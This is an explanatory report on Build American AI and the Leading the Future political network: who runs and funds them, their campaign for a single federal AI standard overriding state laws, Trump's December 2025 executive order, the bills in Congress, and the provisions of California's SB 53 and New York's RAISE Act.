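# Build American AI and the campaign for a single federal AI standard

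## What Build American AI is, who runs it and who funds it

Build American AI is a US advocacy group that campaigns for a single set of national AI rules to replace the laws that states have begun to pass. It is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political network that technology investors and executives launched in August 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. The nonprofit came to public notice that October, when Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that it would buy policy advertising while the network's super PAC worked on elections. In November it began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy.

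The group wants federal preemption, the legal term for federal law displacing state law on the same subject. A moratorium would instead ban states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules to replace them. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium in 2025, but the Senate removed it. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

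Build American AI asks for a federal standard, and its allies call the differing state laws a "patchwork". Transformer, an online publication about the politics of AI, wrote in *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, published in the spring of 2026, that the group and its affiliates had never set out concrete details of that standard. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, called the network's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws.

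### How the network fits together

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign money, and may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4), named for a paragraph of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. Political spending is called dark money when its original donors are undisclosed. Campaign Legal Center, which wants to end unlimited election spending, uses the term critically for the AI industry's nonprofits in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Axios also used the term for Build American AI in its first report on the group.

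A network that owns both kinds of body can do things that neither could do alone. The super PAC can tell people how to vote, at the price of publishing its donors' names. The nonprofit can lobby Congress and advertise all year round for donors who prefer privacy. It can also come close to electioneering. NOTUS explained that a nonprofit may run an "issue ad" that names a candidate and judges the candidate's record on AI. If the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group owes only a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) with the total it raised. (Federal law adds a separate report for broadcast ads that name a candidate in the last weeks before an election.)

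A nonprofit can also give money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as its donor without disclosing the nonprofit's own donors. One super PAC in Public First, the rival network that wants stronger AI rules, received nearly $10 million from the network's nonprofit in the second quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Leading the Future planned from the start to pair super PACs with nonprofits. Under its launch statement, which Georgia CEO published as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the super PACs would support and oppose candidates, while the nonprofits would develop policy, score legislators, organize supporters and answer critics. The network has since grown to five main organizations.

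| Body | Legal form | Role | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects the large gifts and passes money on | Donors and spending, to the FEC |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Advertises in contests among Democrats | Donors and spending, to the FEC |
| American Mission | Super PAC | Advertises for Republicans | Donors and spending, to the FEC |
| Building the Future | Super PAC, announced August 2026 | Backs candidates who favor data centers | Donors and spending, to the FEC |
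| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Issue ads, petitions, pressure on legislators | Yearly totals, to the IRS; no public list of donors |

Leading the Future holds and distributes the network's money. By early June 2026 it had bought no election advertising in its own name, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Separate committees for each party buy the ads. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker critical of the network, puts Think Big's spending at $18.7 million and American Mission's at $16.3 million. This division lets the same donors help Republicans and Democrats without either side's committee having to explain the other's choices. Across the network, $18.8 million went to support Republicans and $10.6 million to support Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million went to oppose one Democrat, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the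 state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future also gave $3 million in early 2026 to American Mission Florida, a state-level branch of the network.

Build American AI announced the newest committee, Building the Future, along with a pro-data-center campaign that was to begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios's *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* described the committee as a 527, after the section of the tax code that covers political organizations. The group said then that it was focusing on issues rather than particular races. By December 1, however, the committee had spent $2.51 million, all of it to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's tracker. Its ads began in mid-October, and it had reported no income through September 30, so voters who saw the first ads could learn nothing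 about its backers from its latest quarterly figures.

### The people and the consultancy they share

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt, a Republican, was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and co-founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that has worked for more than a thousand campaigns and organizations. Vlasto, a Democrat, was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI network.

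Nathan Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI and its public face. Leamer was previously vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory and has also led the Digital First Project, which argues for market-friendly technology policy. Company filings cited by Transformer in *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* list Jill Barclay, a former managing director at Targeted Victory, as the group's president. Barclay was previously treasurer of America Forward Now, which funded a group that attacked politicians skeptical of cryptocurrency. Transformer could not reach Barclay for comment. Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, joined Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 and is registered to lobby on AI for the firm.

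So the head of the super PAC's Republican side and both officers of the nonprofit come from the same firm. Political consulting is a small field, and shared employers prove little by themselves. Transformer reported a more substantial finding, about money, in a second article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. According to the article, the Digital First Project is not a separate legal entity. Leamer told the publication that it is "a project within American Resolve", a 501(c)(4) that Stephen DeMaura set up in 2022 while he was a vice president at Targeted Victory.

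American Resolve's tax filings show that most of its spending in its first two years went to Targeted Victory. In 2022 it took in $505,000 from donors it did not name and spent $266,405, of which $200,405 (75%) went to Targeted Victory for "media consulting placement". It recorded no payroll that year. In 2023 it took in $547,000 and spent $399,473, of which $344,038 (86%) went to Targeted Victory for "media and field services". Its 2024 filing lists $157,500 in spending without a breakdown. Tad Rupp, a partner at Targeted Victory, now runs American Resolve, and Barclay is its secretary.

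Transformer concluded that American Resolve appears to be a channel for funding the firm that created it. The payments are consistent with that, but also with a small nonprofit that has no staff and hires consultants it knows. The filings do not show whether the firm gave fair value for the money. Transformer also pointed to a $20,000 grant in 2022 from American Resolve to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, where Leamer was a board member and DeMaura was an officer. None of these figures concerns Build American AI's own contracts, but they show that Leamer and Barclay had already worked through a nonprofit with undisclosed donors and close ties to Targeted Victory before they took on Build American AI.

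Leamer responded that Transformer's editor and staff had worked for or taken money from Open Philanthropy, the Center for Effective Altruism and the Tarbell Center, and that all three were committed to "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Open Philanthropy is a large funder of AI safety work, the Center for Effective Altruism is a hub of the effective altruism movement, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes Transformer. Transformer acknowledges that tie and publishes a list of its donors. Readers have reason to keep Transformer's backing in mind when it characterizes the network's motives, but the sums come from public tax filings, and Leamer's reply did not dispute them. Leamer gave no list when asked for the donors to Digital First, American Resolve and Build American AI.

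### What the network says it raised, and what it has reported

At the end of January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million in cash. The super PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed the same day, records $50.1 million in gifts and about $210,000 in bank interest. Two smaller gifts made directly to the party-facing committees bring total contributions to about $50.8 million, the figure given in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The donors of the other $74 million or so of the announced sum are not public.

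Unpaid pledges probably account for much of the gap. At its launch the network said it had more than $100 million "committed", which can include money not yet paid, and *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, describes a later total of $140 million as "contributions and commitments". Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave a further $25 million in February 2026, and Leading the Future was then still expecting another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. If the network counted both sums in January, they account for $50 million of the gap.

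The rest may be in nonprofits, which the announced total included and which do not file such accounts with the FEC. The network also claimed $70 million in cash on hand, which would exclude unpaid pledges, but Bloomberg Government could find only $49.6 million in the committees' filings. If the network's figure was right, groups not covered by the federal reports held about $20 million at the start of 2026. Build American AI is the obvious candidate, although state committees could have held some of it.

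The disclosed gifts come from very few people:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, attributed half each to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, half each | $25 million | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, half each | $25 million | Leading the Future | February 11, 2026 |
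| Ron Conway, investor | $500,000 | Think Big | October 21, 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, company of the investor Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | American Mission | Late 2025 |
| Perplexity, AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 |

These add up to $75.85 million, 99% of it from the Andreessen Horowitz founders and the Brockmans. Citation Needed gives a higher total, $80.8 million, but appears to count $5 million twice, once when Leading the Future received it and again when Leading the Future passed it to Think Big.

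Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the network was claiming more than $140 million by April 2026. The super PAC's cash fell from $51 million at the end of March to $31.5 million at the end of June, after it gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. In October the committees together reported $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

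### Where the nonprofit's money comes from

Only one payment to Build American AI is on the public record. Transformer found in FEC data that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025. The super PAC paid out $11.04 million that year, of which $10 million went to other political committees, about $539,000 to running costs, and $500,000 to other disbursements. The payment therefore can't have been $5 million, as one sentence in the NOTUS report seems to say.

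In August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, by its own account. Leading the Future cannot have supplied most of it. Of the roughly $13.4 million that the super PAC spent in the first quarter of 2026, $13 million went to American Mission, Think Big and the Florida committee. In the second quarter the super PAC's cash fell by almost exactly the $20 million it sent to Think Big and American Mission. It entered July with only $31.5 million, so it could not have provided $50 million over the summer either. Nearly all of the nonprofit's money must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely as direct gifts. The law does not require the group to disclose its donors, as Axios noted in *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026).

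The group's yearly IRS return, Form 990, will reveal only a little more about its funding. The form can show total income and payments to large contractors without identifying donors, as American Resolve's returns illustrate. A nonprofit that keeps its books by the calendar year doesn't have to file the return covering August 2026 until May 2027, or November with an extension. Accounts of the group's finances have so far relied on the super PAC's filings and the group's own announcements.

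### Brockman's gifts and OpenAI's denials

The $25 million that Greg and Anna Brockman gave raises the question of whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backs the network. The company denies that it does. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI's statement of June 1, says that the company had given to no super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". The statement does not mention gifts to 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Earlier in the year, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told CNN that OpenAI gives to neither super PACs nor such nonprofits because it wants to keep control of its political spending, as Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

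Leamer told Transformer in a text message on May 3, "For this project I'm funded by four separate entities", and named OpenAI as one of them, according to Transformer's article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. In a later message, Leamer said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew". Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, replied that OpenAI had never given money to any part of the network and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

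Leamer may have used the company's name to mean its president, as people in Washington often do. The FEC filings are consistent with that, since they list the Brockmans and not OpenAI, but they cover only the super PACs. Outsiders have no list of the nonprofit's donors to check Leamer's words or the denials against.

OpenAI's part in the founding is better documented. Lehane has acknowledged that he was consulted while the super PAC was being formed, but denies any current role. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, the first conversations included Lehane, Brockman and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead the network. When asked, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this. Dave Kasten, an AI policy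 strategist also quoted by Obsolete, wrote that congressional offices routinely assume that what Leading the Future wants is what OpenAI wants.

That confusion troubled OpenAI's staff, who pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May. Ten days after the June statement, Brockman told employees in an internal message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and said he regretted that the super PAC had become such a distraction. Citing The New York Times, Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Leading the Future had told the newspaper in February to expect the second $25 million by the end of March. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes the reversal to pressure from staff. The super PAC has since depended on Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave the only large donation it has disclosed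 in 2026.

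## The campaign for one federal standard and what Washington did

Congress rejected the most direct way of overriding state AI laws before Build American AI aired its first ad. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on those laws from that year's budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill was moving under reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, so the moratorium would not have needed Democratic votes. Its supporters had also tried a softer version that made certain federal funds conditional on a state not enforcing its AI laws.

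The margin overstates how firmly senators opposed preemption. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate in the chamber, voted to remove it after a compromise among Republicans collapsed. The moratorium came with no federal rules, so senators had not yet voted on a federal standard with substantive rules, which the industry's new political network began asking for a few months later.

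### The November 2025 campaign

Build American AI started its $10 million campaign on Monday, November 24, 2025. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), published that day, listed television, digital and social media advertising. It also cited a campaign memo describing a plan for 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week, which would average about 19 calls for each of the 535 members of Congress.

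Leamer told CNBC that there was "broad public demand for congressional action and a uniform national approach to AI", and described the campaign as a platform for Americans "excited about the future of AI". In the quoted remarks, Leamer named no state law that Congress should override and no rule that it should adopt. Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was campaigning against, pointed out that omission on CNBC the same morning. Bores agreed that the country should eventually have a federal standard, but said the current question was whether to stop the states before Congress had solved anything.

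Six days before the launch, President Trump had called on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard" in place of separate rules in each state. Leamer shared a photograph from the White House on the same day and wrote that the visit was to discuss "the need for a national AI framework".

The timing alone is weak evidence that the two events were connected. White House officials and congressional Republicans were already working to restrict state AI laws, and a draft executive order on the subject surfaced that same week. The photograph shows that Leamer was in the building, but not whom Leamer met or whether the meeting came before the president's post. If the administration had already settled on the policy, it would also have had its own reasons to invite an advocate who was about to spend $10 million promoting it.

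Relations between the White House and the network were not especially warm either. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* noted that Leading the Future's support for candidates of both parties had caused "chagrin" there. The network also gained a competitor in the Innovation Council, a pro-AI political group aligned with the president. The quarrel seems to have been about elections, particularly industry money helping Democrats. The two sides wanted much the same thing on state AI laws, so the network could still have had influence at the White House, though the photograph doesn't prove that it did.

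### From must-pass bills to an executive order

In November, officials planned to put preemption into a must-pass bill, which Congress cannot easily let fail because it funds the government or the military. A provision that would fail on its own can pass in such a bill because members who dislike it may not want to reject the whole package. CNBC's sources expected preemption to go into a spending measure. Republicans also considered adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill, but left it out, according to *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself*. A separate proposal by Cruz to penalize states with AI laws had also failed to win enough support.

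Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that the White House then turned to an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress. Trump signed it on December 11, 2025, and told reporters that AI companies "can't go to 50 different sources" for approval. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the order the technology industry's return on its investment in Trump after two defeats in Congress.

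The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) uses the same language as the campaign. Its first section says that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" is hardest on start-ups, and calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also says that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders, two complaints that Leamer's launch statement did not make. The order's operative clauses are instructions to federal officials.

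| Section | Who had to act | Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce Secretary | Publish a review that names "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in June |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with laws on that list | March 11, 2026 | Notice still unpublished in June |
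| 6 | Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | 90 days after the review identifies those laws | Had to wait for the review |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | None | Published March 20, 2026 |

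The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which pays to extend high-speed internet. The threat covers only "non-deployment funds", the part of a state's allocation that does not go into building networks. Section 5 also directs every agency to examine whether it can require states to have no conflicting AI law as a condition of discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep the grant by signing an agreement not to enforce the law while receiving the money.

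Section 8 lists exemptions for child safety, for data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and for how state governments buy and use AI. The exemptions limit what the advisers may recommend to Congress, and nothing in the order applies them to the task force or the funding conditions. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes the child safety exemption too broadly, as a carve-out from the federal preemption efforts.

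None of this voided any state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes override conflicting state laws. An executive order directs the people who work for the president, and it can bind a state only where Congress or the Constitution has already granted that power. The Justice Department therefore has to persuade a judge that a particular state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law, and an agency that withholds a grant needs a statute that allows the condition. As ZwillGen told its clients, state AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts. On his own, Trump could only make such laws riskier to pass and more expensive to defend.

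### How the administration used the order

The Justice Department set up its task force a day early. The other agencies with a March 11 deadline missed it, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, found in June that the Commerce Department had published neither its review nor its broadband notice. Those delays held up other parts of the order, because the funding penalty and the Federal Communications Commission's proceeding both depend on the list of onerous laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) noted that the assignments were hard because the agencies needed novel policies that would survive in court. Meanwhile, White House officials called legislators in Republican states to get individual AI bills changed. These calls needed no legal theory, and they may have mattered more to a bill's sponsor than a task force that had not yet filed a case.

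The Justice Department entered its first prominent case on April 24, when it moved to join a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law the order mentions. The department argued that the law violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups defined by race or sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

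That argument left the order's broader theory untested. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the department's complaint did not discuss effects on other states and that its press statement did not mention the task force. A win on equal protection would have threatened laws about bias but done little against a safety law such as California's SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had already repealed its law by July, when the administration released a further proposal that cited the law.

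### The framework and the bills in Congress

The four-page recommendation to Congress arrived on March 20, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) summarizes it under six aims: protecting children, strengthening communities, respecting creators' rights, preventing censorship, removing barriers to innovation and training workers. According to the release, the framework can succeed only if it applies uniformly across the country. The release mentions national security concerns but does not require AI developers to test their most capable models or report accidents. States would therefore have lost power over a subject on which the summary offered few federal rules, the same objection that the moratorium had faced.

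Opinion in Washington changed in the following weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at computer hacking. Administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to take them seriously, Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Section 121 would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Because the ban applied to development, a state could not have told a company how to test a model during training,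 but on a natural reading it could still have regulated an employer who used the finished model to screen job applicants. Laws that place duties on developers because of how others use their products would have been harder to classify.

Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced too much state law. At least one safety group told Roll Call that the draft's protections were too weak (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

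The two sponsors came back on July 23 with the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every covered developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, and would tell the government about critical safety incidents.
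- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would have to retain an outside verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, with continuing access to unredacted records.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could impose a 45-day suspension on a provisional finding and a renewable 90-day suspension on a final one.

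In exchange, section 9 would stop states from imposing new requirements for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. State laws on the use of AI, on minors and on states' own purchases would still be allowed. Obernolte's office presented the bill as a uniform standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The bill came closer than any previous bill in Congress to what Build American AI was asking for.

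The new clause covered fewer subjects than the June draft but had no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the missing expiry date. It also objected that state rules would lose force immediately, while the market of licensed verifiers meant to replace them would take years to build. The organization's president, Brad Carson, also helps lead the rival network Public First, but the objection about timing follows from the bill's design, since the summary gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to write the rules for licensing verifiers.

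On November 19 Trahan replaced the original clause, which worked as a ceiling on state laws, with "floor preemption", according to a new summary from her office. Federal rules would set a minimum, and state laws that protect people more would stand. The change matters greatly to the campaign because California, New York and Illinois could keep stricter laws, and companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that the full text had not been released.

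### Where matters stood in December 2026

Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by early December. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Any that fail to pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again with a Democratic majority in the House. Congress could still add an override to a must-pass bill before then. Otherwise the campaign will have to win over Democrats, whose lead negotiator has just moved from a federal standard that states could not exceed to one that would let them set stricter rules.

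*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report published six months after the order, found that states were passing more AI laws, and narrower ones. Lawmakers had backed away from sweeping measures on bias, several of which governors had vetoed or derailed as too hard on the industry. They were turning to chatbots that talk with children, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked for a veto. The retreat on bias suits the administration, but the governors contributed to it at least as much as the order did.

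Leading the Future has meanwhile softened how it describes its goals. In an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want*, Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, denied that it opposes state laws and cited its support for the RAISE Act. By then the network had spent millions of dollars against Bores, the law's sponsor. Vlasto also asked in the interview for a "broad, national, consistent framework", and the network could accept a state law once the governor has signed it and still want Congress to override it.

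### The supporter list and the turn to data centers

Leamer had claimed "broad public demand" at the launch, and during 2026 the group told Axios that it had 500,000 supporters. It gathered their names through paid advertising that cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly $1.00 to $1.20 per name. Carson called the list "vaporware", a software industry term for a product that a company has announced but that doesn't really exist.

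Carson runs the competing operation and had good reason to belittle this one. Advocacy groups of all kinds recruit through advertising, and a person who signs up after seeing an ad may hold the opinion sincerely. But half a million names are limited evidence of a movement, because signing up takes a few seconds and the total depends heavily on how much the group spends to find willing people. The total also doesn't show how many others saw the ads and disagreed. A count of supporters who later called a legislator or came to a meeting would be better evidence, but the group's headline figure doesn't separate them from those who only left their details.

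At the end of August 2026, Build American AI turned to a more local issue with a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin in support of data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Axios reported that the group planned to spend millions of dollars in battleground states, partly on paid advertising, as opposition to data centers was becoming a defining issue of the midterm elections.

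The single federal standard that the group had campaigned for the previous November would not, on the administration's terms, settle most disputes over data centers, so the group would have to win them state by state. Local boards and state regulators make many of the decisions about where a data center may be built and what it pays for electricity. Trump's order had expressly excluded data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, from the matters that a federal AI law should take away from the states.

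## The arguments for and against overriding state AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the state laws that come up most often in the dispute over federal preemption. Both address catastrophes that the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, might cause or help people cause, and both place duties on the companies that train those models.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

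The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control.

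California's law requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The law protects safety staff who report serious dangers, even if the company has broken no law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the law's effective date as January 1, 2026.

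The RAISE Act was tougher when New York legislators passed it in June 2025. That version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025), a repost of a CNBC article. It forbade them to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley.

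The amending law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. The final law also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes.

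| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Companies that spent over $100 million on training compute | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on release | None | Where a model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
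| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

New York kept some requirements that California's law lacks. Large developers must file a statement every two years naming their major owners and pay a share of the state's spending to administer the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules, so the two laws could differ more over time.

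### The case for one federal rule

Build American AI's own arguments are short and general. Transformer found that the group's ads asked people to help the industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home", and attacked "state-by-state AI rules". Leamer told the conservative Daily Signal that a national framework was essential for the country to remain "the global leader in innovation, job creation, and user safety" (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*). None of these statements criticized SB 53 or the RAISE Act by name.

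Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act by name. In November 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto called it "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. They meant the original bill, and Vlasto has since cited the network's support for the law. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* criticized proposals in both states. In *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, Joe Lonsdale, another donor to the network, defended the 2025 plan to preempt state laws.

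These allies supply most of the detail behind the campaign's claims. They argue that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten employees needs roughly the same legal advice about a new statute as one with ten thousand, and each additional state's law adds to the cost. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group that wants preemption, argues that state laws also harm businesses that only use AI, because these businesses may lose access to new models or be unsure how they are allowed to use them.

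Critics of state AI laws object that large states can effectively set rules for the rest of the country. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argues that a company operating nationwide ends up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. California's legislators can then shape a product sold in Ohio, whose voters don't elect them. Andreessen Horowitz proposes that Congress govern the national market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The firm also argues that many state AI bills risk violating the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. That argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states.

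Leamer wrote *Comment to the Record on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025) for the Digital First Project eight months before the campaign began. The comment argued that 5G mobile networks had shown how standardization and open interfaces encourage innovation and stop customers from becoming dependent on one supplier. It also warned against repeating the country's reliance on Chinese telecom equipment. Its three priorities were infrastructure, government purchasing and foreign threats, and it did not mention state AI laws. The 5G comparison is a good argument for common technical standards, which let rival companies' equipment work together, but it has little bearing on how quickly a company should report an accident.

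Bullock, who opposed the June draft's preemption clause, makes a stronger argument for federal rules, which is that states lack the staff and expertise to supervise frontier developers. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more. The US Commerce Department could set minimum standards. This argument supports passing a federal law but doesn't by itself justify cancelling the state ones.

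### The case for letting states act

Opponents of preemption start from Congress's record. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) points out that Congress has been trying to pass a national data privacy law for more than a decade. States told to wait for federal AI rules may also have to wait a long time.

Bores, who wants a federal standard but would not halt state laws in the meantime, accepts part of the campaign's argument. In an NPR interview published by KAXE as *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025), Bores agreed that 50 different state standards with no federal one could in theory hamstring development, but said the country was nowhere near that point. Bores's federal plan would require independent safety testing of powerful models and reporting of cybersecurity incidents.

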